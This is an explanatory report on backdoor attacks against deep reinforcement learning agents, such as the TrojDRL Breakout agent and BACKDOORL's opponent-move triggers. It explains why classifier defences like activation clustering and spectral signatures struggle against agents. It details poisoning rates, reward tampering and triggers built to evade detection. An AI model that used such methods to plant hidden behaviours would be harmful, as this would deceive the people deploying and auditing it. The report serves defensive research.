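# Why backdoor defences built for supervised learning fail on deep reinforcement learning agents

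## Backdoors in classifiers and in agents trained by reward

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network, usually during training. The network works normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input, then switches to the planted behaviour. Early work on backdoors dealt with classifiers, networks that sort images or other inputs into labelled categories, and the best-known defences date from that work. Activation clustering searches the training data for tampered examples, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger from the network's outputs, and pruning removes neurons that may carry the backdoor.

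Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a network by trial and error, without a labelled dataset, to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The trained network, called an agent, might play a video game, move a simulated robot or manage a simulated wireless network. Attackers can plant backdoors in agents too, and defences built for classifiers work poorly on them. One explanation is that reinforcement learning is unstable and its training data shift as the agent improves. Others are that the poisoned data may be extremely rare, or that the trigger may be spread over many moments, so no single image contains it.

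### A stop sign and a game of Breakout

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the standard example of a backdoored classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square near the bottom to its training set, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network with no backdoor. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

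A customer who tests this network on ordinary photographs will find almost nothing wrong, because none of them has a yellow square in it. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

The agent example comes from Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues trained an agent with a backdoor triggered by a grey three-by-three-pixel square in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game happens. Without the square, the agent played as well as a normal one. With it, the agent almost always chose the same action and lost a life after 24 frames on average, about the time between two hits of the ball on the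 paddle. A normal agent shown the same square lasted 822 frames.

According to Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the main difference between the two settings is that an agent's decisions influence the states and rewards that follow, while a classifier's outputs are independent across examples. Misreading one stop sign does not affect how a classifier reads the next photograph, but when an agent moves the paddle the wrong way, the paddle is in the wrong place for the next decision and perhaps for the ten after that.

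### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a loop. At each timestep *t*, the agent receives a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, such as the current screen of a game, and picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The environment then returns a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*, which is a single number, and the next state, which depends on the current state and the action. The loop repeats until the episode ends, for example when the game is over. An agent often receives only an observation, which is a partial view of the state, but much of the backdoor literature uses "state" and "observation" interchangeably.

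The policy, written π, is the network that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many episodes, since both the policy and the environment can involve chance. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately.

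A reward tells the agent how things went at one moment, which is a poor guide on its own: a good move in Breakout may pay off only when the ball comes back. So most algorithms also learn a value function. *V(s)* is the return that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it carries on with its current policy. *Q(s, a)* is the same expectation when the agent first takes action *a*. The difference between them is the advantage:

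$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and currently does each half the time. Going left leads to an expected return of 7 and going right to 3. The value of the state is then 5, and the advantage is +2 for left and −2 for right, so training should make left more likely.

Actor-critic algorithms do this with two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates *V*. The agent plays for a stretch, and the algorithm works out for each step how much reward actually followed. Subtracting the critic's estimate from that figure gives an estimate of the advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the actor's weights along the gradient

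$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights. In words: raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic expected, lower the probability of those that turned out worse, and do so in proportion to the surprise. The critic's own weights move so as to shrink the squared gap between its estimates and the rewards that followed. Then the slightly altered policy plays the next stretch, and its games become the next batch of training data.

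The relevant version is A3C, introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016). Several copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared set of weights, which made training more stable. On Atari games, A3C beat the best earlier method in half the training time, using one ordinary multi-core processor.

In reinforcement learning, the environment scores the agent's actions but doesn't provide labels showing which actions were right. There is also no fixed dataset, because the agent generates its own data as it trains. These differences matter because a defence built for classifiers may need a list of training examples, each labelled with a class.

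### When a policy counts as backdoored

Kiourti and colleagues define a backdoored policy by its return. Write π for a normally trained policy and π̃ for the backdoored one. Write *E* for the clean environment, a copy of the task in which the trigger never appears, and *Ẽ* for the same environment with the trigger present. In the clean environment the two policies must perform almost equally well:

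$$|J(\pi,E)-J(\tilde\pi,E)|<\varepsilon_1$$

where ε₁ is some small number. With the trigger present, the backdoored policy must do much worse, so the attacker tries to make this difference as large as possible:

$$J(\pi,\tilde E)-J(\tilde\pi,\tilde E)$$

They also check that the normal policy's return barely changes when the trigger appears. This is meant to rule out false alarms. For example, a patch that covered the ball in Breakout would lower any policy's return, but it wouldn't be a backdoor.

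*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor by the agent's actions. The backdoored policy should give roughly the same action probabilities as a clean policy on ordinary inputs, and roughly those of a policy chosen by the attacker on triggered inputs. The two definitions usually agree, but two agents can earn the same return by playing quite differently, so an equal score in the clean environment does not show that their action probabilities match. Yu and colleagues also warn that rewards may look normal even while a backdoor is active. A defence that waits for a sharp fall in return, the typical sign of a backdoor in an agent, will therefore miss some cases.

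Backdoors also differ in what they make the agent do. A targeted backdoor forces one chosen action whenever the trigger appears. An untargeted backdoor makes the agent act badly without forcing a particular action, for example by making it choose almost at random. Classifiers can have both kinds. In another version of the traffic-sign attack, Gu and colleagues gave signs with the yellow square a random wrong label, and accuracy on those pictures fell to 1.3%. For an agent driving a vehicle, random steering could be as harmful as a steady left turn. It is also harder to spot in the outputs, because no single action stands out.

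For a targeted backdoor, the attack success rate is how often the agent takes the action the attacker chose when the trigger is present. An untargeted backdoor has no chosen action to count, so researchers measure how much return the agent loses or how soon it fails.

### Patches, ordinary objects and sequences of moves

The grey square in Breakout is a patch trigger, which the attacker pastes into the image. A single frame containing it is enough to set off the backdoor. Patches suit experiments well, but they are a somewhat artificial threat because the attacker must be able to alter what the agent sees.

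Vyas describes in-distribution triggers, which combine ordinary elements of the environment in a way that almost never occurs naturally, so the attacker doesn't need to paste anything in. A filter that looks for strange pixels cannot detect these triggers, because every object in view belongs to the game.

A trigger can also be a series of events. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) argued in *BACKDOORL* that earlier attacks were limited to simple systems such as Atari games because they required arbitrary changes to the agent's observations. They instead studied contests between two agents, where the trigger is a particular sequence of moves by the opponent. The victim sees only an opponent moving, and it begins to lose after that sequence.

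*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored policy by dividing all possible states into those where the trigger is inactive and those where it is active. The agent follows a policy that tries to win in the inactive states and one that fails fast in the active states. A patch fits this description as a trigger sequence of length one. Trigger sequences can run to tens or hundreds of timesteps, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With just four possible moves, there are more than a million ten-step sequences, so a defender who has to test candidates needs an efficient way to search them.

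### TrojDRL and how little poison it took

TrojDRL, published in 2020 after a 2019 preprint, was the first demonstration of a backdoor on a modern DRL algorithm, a parallel actor-critic method of the A3C family. Kiourti and colleagues mention one earlier attempt by others, on policies with a built-in memory. That backdoor sometimes activated on its own and worsened the agent's performance on clean inputs, which did not happen with their own agents.

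The experiments covered five Atari games. Each agent saw 80 million states in training, and for a targeted backdoor the attacker had to alter only 20,000 of them, a poisoning rate (the altered share of the training data) of 0.025%. Untargeted backdoors took between 80,000 and 320,000 states depending on the game, or at most 0.4%. The attacker altered both the image and its reward, so the agent learned the planted behaviour the same way it learned the game. With the trigger on screen, agents with targeted backdoors chose the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time.

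For comparison, Gu and colleagues reported success on handwritten digits with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set, and Vyas gives less than 5% as a common figure for neural networks in general. A defender has to search 80 million frames to find the 20,000 altered ones. The attacker also has a reason to keep the rate low, because any customer would notice an agent that couldn't play. When Kiourti and colleagues poisoned a million states, a little over 1%, the Breakout agent failed to learn the game at all.

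They measured the damage by time to failure, the number of consecutive states that must contain the trigger before the agent loses a life. In the averages below, "outsourced" means that the attacker ran the training, and "tampered" means that the attacker controlled only the environment.

| Game | Normal agent | Targeted, outsourced | Targeted, tampered | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 822 | 24 | 27 | 32 |
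| Qbert | 570 | 34 | 35 | 68 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 33 | 40 | 124 |
| Space Invaders | 221 | 75 | 140 | 102 |
| Crazy Climber | 664 | 423 | 483 | 446 |

The effect is very large in Breakout and modest in Crazy Climber, where the spread between runs was about as large as the averages. Survival is a misleading measure in Crazy Climber because the backdoored agents stayed alive but scored nothing, while the normal agent gained 13,870 points on average before it failed. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that untargeted backdoors work as well as targeted ones. That holds for Breakout, but in Seaquest the untargeted agent survived three to four times as long as the targeted ones, so the conclusion is slightly overstated.

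The preprint *TrojDRL* (2019) also compares the agents on Breakout screens without the trigger. The three backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 states on average and the normal agent lasted 613, with a wide spread in every case, so nobody could identify the backdoored agents from these figures.

The same work gave the first evidence that classifier defences work poorly on agents. Clustering did not isolate the poisoned states, and Neural Cleanse found the trigger of a targeted backdoor but missed the trigger of an untargeted one. Nearly everything published since has used similar test beds. Vyas used Atari and MiniGrid, a set of small grid navigation tasks, and lists this as a limitation. Chen and colleagues used Atari, a simulated wireless network and contests between simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Because the evidence comes from games, simulated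 control and robotics, it does not show whether the findings hold for language models.

### What a defender has to work with

Every defence presupposes some kind of access, and comparing defences without asking about access is close to meaningless.

The training data are available only to someone who ran the training. Kiourti and colleagues describe a client who trains an agent on a trusted machine but in an environment that an attacker has tampered with, for example by hacking the simulator. This client can record every state, action and reward, and could in principle search the records for poison. A client who paid a cloud provider to do the training, or who downloaded a finished agent, has no such records and so cannot use activation clustering, which needs the training data.

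A client in that position may still have the finished network. With its weights, a defender can observe individual neurons, compute gradients, remove parts of the network or train it further, though they may lack the resources for more training. Yu and colleagues assume a defender who has only the final policy and cannot retrain it.

A clean environment also helps the defender, who can use it to measure the agent's normal reward, record its normal neuron activity and retrain it without the trigger appearing. However, the defender has to know that the environment is clean. Any unmodified copy of the game will do if the trigger is a pasted patch, but even an unmodified copy could on rare occasions produce a trigger made of ordinary objects. Some defences also depend on clean environments more than their stated assumptions suggest. The method of Yu and colleagues needs not only the final policy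 but also runs known to be clean, which it uses to set its alarm thresholds.

The most restricted defender can only watch the agent run, perhaps through a commercial interface that accepts observations and returns actions. Chen and colleagues design for this case, assuming no access to weights or training data and no guarantee that the environment is free of triggers. They do assume a simulator in which to try out sequences of moves. They argue that simulators are increasingly available, since companies already build digital copies of robots, factories and networks for safety testing. That seems fair for robotics, but less obvious for a system whose environment includes other people's agents.

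Chen and colleagues also compared eight earlier defences on these points. Six need the model's parameters, five need clean data and four involve fine-tuning, which means further training of the suspect network. Only REStore needs none of the three, and it was designed for supervised learning.

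## What makes reinforcement learning unstable

Detecting a backdoor requires a reference for what is normal. A classifier's fixed training set provides one, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such reference because its data and learning targets change as it improves (non-stationarity). The agent also tries actions that do not currently look best (exploration), and every action changes what it sees next (sequential feedback).

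### The data depend on the policy

An agent's training data consist of the states it visits. For an episode of *T* steps, the state-visitation distribution gives the share of time that an agent following policy π spends in each state *s*:

$$d_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses this form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) uses a discounted version that multiplies each term by γ<sup>t</sup>, so earlier visits get more weight. Both versions depend on the policy π, so changing the policy changes the distribution even when the environment stays the same.

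Take a game with three rooms in a row and a door between each room and the next. An episode lasts three steps. The agent starts in the first room and gets through each door with probability *p*. If it misses a door, it stays in that room until the episode ends. It therefore reaches the last room in *p*² of episodes, which is 25% when *p* = 0.5 and about 90% when *p* = 0.95. The formula above gives these shares of the agent's time:

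| Room | Early policy (*p* = 0.5) | Later policy (*p* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 37% |
| Second | 25% | 33% |
| Last | 8% | 30% |

A defender might record the early agent's states as a sample of normal behaviour, and later treat anything rare in that sample as suspicious. The last room would then look suspicious, although the later agent reaches it in nine episodes out of ten. The problem is worse in longer games. With ten doors, the early agent reaches the last room in about 0.1% of episodes and the later agent in about 60%. A rule that flagged any state found in fewer than 1% of the early episodes would flag the last room, even though nobody has tampered with the agent and it reaches that room more often only because it has learned to open doors.

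The agent's current policy also affects the data it trains on next. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so most of its new data come from the left side. If an update makes moving right look better, most of the new data then come from the right. They warn that such feedback loops can leave the agent stuck with a poor strategy or make its weights diverge.

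The deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates *Q(s, a)* for every action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It uses experience replay to dampen the feedback loop between its behaviour and its training data, storing its most recent million frames and training on random samples from them. Mixing old behaviour with new makes the training data drift more gradually, but it still drifts because new frames keep replacing old ones.

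### The learning targets move too

The label on a photograph of a stop sign is the same on the first day of training as on the last. DQN has no such label. It trains its estimate for a state and action towards this target:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, and θ⁻ is an earlier copy of the network's weights. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for hitting a brick, γ is 0.99, and the earlier copy values the best next action at 10. The target is then 10.9. A few thousand updates later, the copy may value the same next action at 20, which raises the target to 20.8 even though the screen, the action and the reward are unchanged.

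Using an older copy of the weights keeps the target fixed for a while, so it moves in jumps. Bootstrapping still causes problems in recent systems. *FlashSAC* (2026), a training method for robot control, reports that more data and larger models speed up training but do not prevent the instability from bootstrapped updates, which gets worse as the model grows.

Drifting data and moving targets do not explain all of an agent's instability. They don't account for how often its top-ranked action changes after one update of its weights. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that on Atari games, this action changed in roughly 10% of states. When the researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

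At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each state. A classifier learning handwritten digits changed its answer about ten times per picture over its whole training, though Schaul and colleagues note that the two cases are not fully comparable.

They then tested the obvious explanations. The churn continued when they fixed the data, and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns that actually followed. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network's learning with a simple linear model. Their best explanation is that deep networks with noisy updates change their outputs far beyond the examples they have just trained on. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) likewise defines churn as unexpected changes in the outputs for states outside the current training batch.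 So an agent's behaviour can shift a lot from one update to the next even when its data and targets stay fixed.

### Unusual actions are normal during training

An agent that always took the action it currently rated highest might never find a better one. DQN therefore takes some actions at random, regardless of what is on the screen. Mnih and colleagues started with entirely random play, lowered the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames, and kept it there for the remaining nine million.

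Actor-critic agents explore differently, by sampling from the policy's own probabilities. If a policy gives an action a 2% chance in every state, the agent will take it about 20 times in a thousand steps. For a robot whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint, the usual choice is a bell curve:

$$a\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\mu(s),\,\sigma^2 I\right)$$

The network outputs the average action μ(*s*), and σ sets how far the sampled actions spread around it.

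This spread affects how stable training is, as well as how the actions look. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied it in PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm in which σ can shrink too early. The paper proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that the typical gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ as σ shrinks. The sharpness of the loss, meaning how strongly it curves around the current weights, grows in proportion to 1/σ². Halving the spread roughly doubles the gradient and quadruples the sharpness. The actions of an agent that explores less may therefore look steadier while its training becomes less stable.

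Agents can explore without deliberately random actions, because each update can change which actions they prefer, an effect called churn. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions after a short initial phase, many agents still learned well. When they also removed most of the churn from the agents' play, performance collapsed in most games. An odd action in a training log may therefore be a random draw or a side effect of the last update, so on its own it is very weak evidence of a backdoor.

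Reinforcement learning also has no labelled correct action to compare the agent's action with. While the ball in Breakout is far away, several paddle moves may be equally good. Schaul and colleagues found that agents whose scores had stopped changing still switched their preferred action in about 5% of states per update, including in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal. Two equally good agents, or the same agent a minute apart in training, can therefore choose different actions in the same state.

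### One action changes everything after it

Ross and colleagues studied the effect of early mistakes in agents that learn by copying an expert, where it is easiest to calculate. Suppose such an agent errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If every step were independent, it would make *T*ε mistakes in *T* steps. But after one mistake the agent may be somewhere that the expert never went, so its training data don't cover the situation, and it may go wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step *t* can then lead to *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes in all. Adding this up over the episode gives a rough version of their result:

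$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

If the error rate ε is one in a thousand and an episode lasts *T* = 1,000 steps, independent errors would give one mistake per episode on average. The bound *T*²ε allows up to 1,000, which is a mistake at every step.

That is the worst case, although Ross and colleagues cite problems where mistakes do grow this way. If the agent can get back on track within a few steps, mistakes grow only in proportion to *T*. For example, a car can recover from drifting onto the verge but not from going over a cliff. The harm from one bad action therefore depends on the environment as much as on the agent.

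To fix this, they let the agent act, asked the expert what the agent should have done in the states it reached, added those answers to the dataset and trained again. This method has much better guarantees, and it did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. But it fixes sequential errors by making the training data depend on the current policy, so the dataset changes as the agent learns.

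Rewards make the problem harder because they can arrive late. Mnih and colleagues note that the feedback on an action may come thousands of timesteps afterwards. In the three-room game, suppose the second door needs a key from the first room. An agent that walks past the key loses nothing at the time but fails later at the second door, where it may be doing everything right. Discounting also makes such a late signal very weak. When the reward drops, the timing can therefore be a poor guide to which action caused the drop.

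Because the agent collects its data in sequence, the data is also repetitive. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a thousand of them hold much less information than a thousand photographs of different road signs. Experience replay shuffles the frames before training, which helps the learning algorithm, but each frame still depends on the agent's earlier actions.

### Two runs of the same algorithm can differ widely

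The simplest way to measure instability is to train the same agent several times and change only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the network's starting weights and the actions it samples. Henderson and colleagues used TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, to train ten agents to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, with identical settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. In a statistical test, the two learning curves appeared to come from different distributions (*p* = 0.0016). A researcher comparing the groups could easily have concluded that one used a better algorithm.

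Results also depended on the software implementation. With the same network size, three published implementations of TRPO reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the cheetah task.

These results are old, but the problem persists. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average score. This was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

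A few runs can also give similar scores by chance. This happened with the first three seeds on two of the tasks, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. Many experiments on agents use only three runs. The churn experiments did too, but the effect appeared across 15 games and two quite different agents, so seed noise is unlikely to explain it.

Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, which helps in finding software errors, but the result may not be typical of runs with other seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced identical agents, while five runs with different seeds produced final returns that varied by about 7% of the average.

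It is harder to say how much of this spread comes from the agent generating its own data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) examined agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recordings, and found little variation between seeds: the average variances correspond to a standard deviation of roughly three to eight percentage points in the success rate. This fits the idea that fixed data make training steadier, but the evidence is weak because the tasks differ from those in CRAX and the spread in GzDRL was also modest.

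### Neurons go quiet

Non-stationarity also leaves traces inside the network. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how strongly each neuron responds compared with its neighbours. For neuron *i* in a layer of *H* neurons, with activation *h<sub>i</sub>(x)* on input *x*, they compute

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

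where *D* is the set of inputs. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. If the layer's average activation is 2 and one neuron averages 0.1, that neuron scores 0.05 and is dormant at τ = 0.1.

The share of dormant neurons rose steadily while DQN trained. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues first trained an image classifier. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the labels were reshuffled during training, with a jump at each reshuffle. They then trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so the input data could not drift. Dormant neurons still accumulated with the usual moving targets, but declined when the targets were fixed. Moving targets therefore seem to be the main cause of dormancy, while drifting inputs seem to be a minor cause at most.

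Dormant neurons tended to stay dormant, and removing them during training did not hurt performance, so the network had in effect become smaller. A network with many dormant neurons was also worse at learning a new fixed target than a freshly initialised network.

The score depends on *D*, so a list of quiet neurons is only as reliable as the inputs used to produce it. In the three-room example, a neuron that responds only to the last room would score low on the early agent's data and much higher on the later agent's, even if the neuron had not changed.

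Scoring neurons by their activation may also pick out the wrong ones in newer networks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that activation doesn't reliably show whether a neuron is still learning. They keep the formula but replace each activation with the size of the gradient that the neuron receives. In a modern network learning to make a simulated dog walk, the activation score missed neurons that had stopped learning and flagged many that were still learning well.

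Now-common features, such as normalisation layers and connections that skip layers, help to explain the mismatch. State-of-the-art agents still have inactive neurons by the gradient measure, and performance falls as the share of these neurons grows. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) proposes another criterion for teams of agents and reports that it works better than dormancy. Researchers agree that neurons stop contributing during training, but not on how to identify them.

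### Agents can lose the ability to learn

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning as its data change. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by giving the network a small new task and a fixed number of training steps:

$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

*L* is the network's error on the new task. If training cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 80%. Training barely reduces the error of a network that has lost its plasticity.

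In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, keeping the friction of the floor constant for 50 million steps. On average over 30 runs, the ant improved for about three million steps and then got worse. By 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, and by the end most of the network's neurons had gone dormant. Because the environment never changed, the shifts in the data came from the agent's own behaviour.

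This also happens outside reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues gave image classifiers a long series of tasks, each with a new pair of categories to distinguish. The classifiers got up to 88% of test pictures right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model. Ordinary supervised learning avoids the problem because its data don't keep changing. Keeping the weights small and continually resetting a tiny share of little-used neurons largely preserved the ant's ability to learn, so the collapse isn't inevitable for agents either.

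In recent work, Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents on three simulated movement tasks and added random noise to their observations. Resetting the whole network every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and its advantage tended to grow with the noise. It didn't help on the easiest task, where noise could even preserve plasticity. In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates grew out of control, and gradual loss of plasticity played a smaller part, so a defender could not assume that loss of plasticity had caused a failure there.

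Grieco and colleagues say that there is still no consensus on what causes plasticity loss, and that most proposed explanations have counterexamples. They suggest that, at least in PPO, the cause is a shrinking spread in the agent's actions. *SingularClip* (2026) lists several mechanisms besides dormant neurons. Gradients remembered from earlier tasks can push the weights in the wrong direction, and growing weights can make each update too small to matter. Ma, Lin and colleagues found in *Angel or Demon* (2026) that planting a backdoor can add to the instability. An attack may therefore disturb the measurements a defender relies on.

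Together, these properties break four assumptions that hold reasonably well in ordinary supervised learning:

| Assumption | What breaks it | What happens in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Non-stationarity | Each new policy visits different states |
| One correct label per input | Non-stationarity and exploration | Value targets move, actions are partly random, and several may be equally good |
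| Independent examples | Sequential feedback | Each action affects later states, and its reward may come much later |
| Stable set of active neurons | Non-stationarity, especially moving targets | Neurons go dormant, and activity depends on which states the agent visits |

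## Searching the training data: activation clustering and spectral signatures

A defender who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples. The two standard methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, date from 2018. Each compares examples that share a label, using the activations in one of the network's last layers. Both worked very well on classifiers when one label had many poisoned examples. Agents have actions instead of labels, and often nobody keeps their training data.

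### Splitting each label in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed the first of these methods. (The lead author is a different Chen from that of *Plan2Cleanse*.) A backdoored classifier gives the same answer to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a yellow square, but for different reasons. The real sign has the features of a speed-limit sign. The other has the features of a stop sign plus the square. This difference should show up in the last hidden layer, just before the output. The method has six steps:

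1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by label.
4. Reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which rewrites the data as a few statistically independent signals.
5. Split each group in two with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one, keeping the squared distances small.
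6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is the delicate one, because k-means returns two clusters even for a label with no poison in it. The quickest test is size. Clean labels split roughly in half, or 30 to 70 at worst, while poison making up 15% of a label formed a cluster of about 15%. Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how well a point fits its own cluster:

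$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here *a* is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the other cluster. An average score near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and an average score near 0 means the split is arbitrary. Clean labels averaged at most 0.11. Most poisoned labels averaged 0.15 or more, but two averaged 0.10 and 0.09, so they could not have been detected from the score alone.

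In the slowest test, which worked best, the defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the excluded examples. The new network should still classify real speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but it should classify stop signs with a yellow square as stop signs because it never learned the backdoor.

When 10% of each label was poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of handwritten digits as clean or poisoned, and it did about as well at 15% and 33%. It made no mistakes on traffic signs at 15% and 33%, or on film reviews at 10%. Chen and colleagues did not test lower rates, and on traffic signs they could not have, because the model did not learn the backdoor when poisoned images made up 10% or less of the target label.

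They also tested whether the method works when one label covers several kinds of image. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly into poisoned and clean, without splitting the 7s from the 8s. They think this is because the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but not a 7 from an 8, since those shared a label.

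Researchers still use activation clustering for classifiers. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), on medical images, flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the label. Without such a limit, every clean label would produce a false alarm. Even this limit would have flagged two clean labels in the 2018 experiments, which split 30 to 70. The method can also miss poisoned examples in an ordinary classifier. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a subtle trigger such as a single pixel can leave them too close to the clean examples to separate.

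### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two clusters with a score for each example. Take all *n* examples with one label, and write *R(x<sub>i</sub>)* for the network's internal features of example *i*. Subtract the average *R̄* from each, and find the direction *v* along which the centred features vary most. In the language of linear algebra, *v* is the top right singular vector of the matrix of centred features. The outlier score is

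$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose the clean examples lie around 0 along *v*, and the poisoned ones, a tenth of the total, lie around 8. The average is then 0.8. A typical clean example scores 0.8² = 0.64, and a typical poisoned one scores 7.2², or about 52. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from scratch. The defender removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect, so they have to guess the poisoning rate.

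The method relies on the poison pulling the features in a common direction, strongly enough to dominate the natural variation. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups are separable if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where μ<sub>D</sub> and μ<sub>W</sub> are the average features of clean and poisoned examples, σ² is a ceiling on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the label. With 10% poison, the averages must lie about 7.7σ apart, and with 5% about 11σ. Separation may still be possible when the condition fails, but the guarantee gets harder to meet as the poison gets rarer.

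Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, equal to 5% or 10% of that label's images but only about 0.5% or 1% of the dataset. In most runs, one round of removal left at most a handful of poisoned images, though the worst run left 57 out of 250. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a network trained without poisoned images. When cats and dogs shared the single label "pets", the method still removed every poisoned car image from that label.

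Spectral signatures can fail badly on classifiers too. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on its own attack, with 100 poisoned images in a category of several hundred. The defence was told which category to search and allowed to flag 135 images. For most pairs of categories it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half. The poisoned images had nearly the same features as the clean ones, so the score could detect little difference between them. A failure of this method on an agent is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause.

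### What changes when the label is an action

The nearest thing an agent has to a label is the action it took. This creates several difficulties, but experiments support only one of them, which is that an agent can take the same action in very different states. The other difficulties are supported only by argument.

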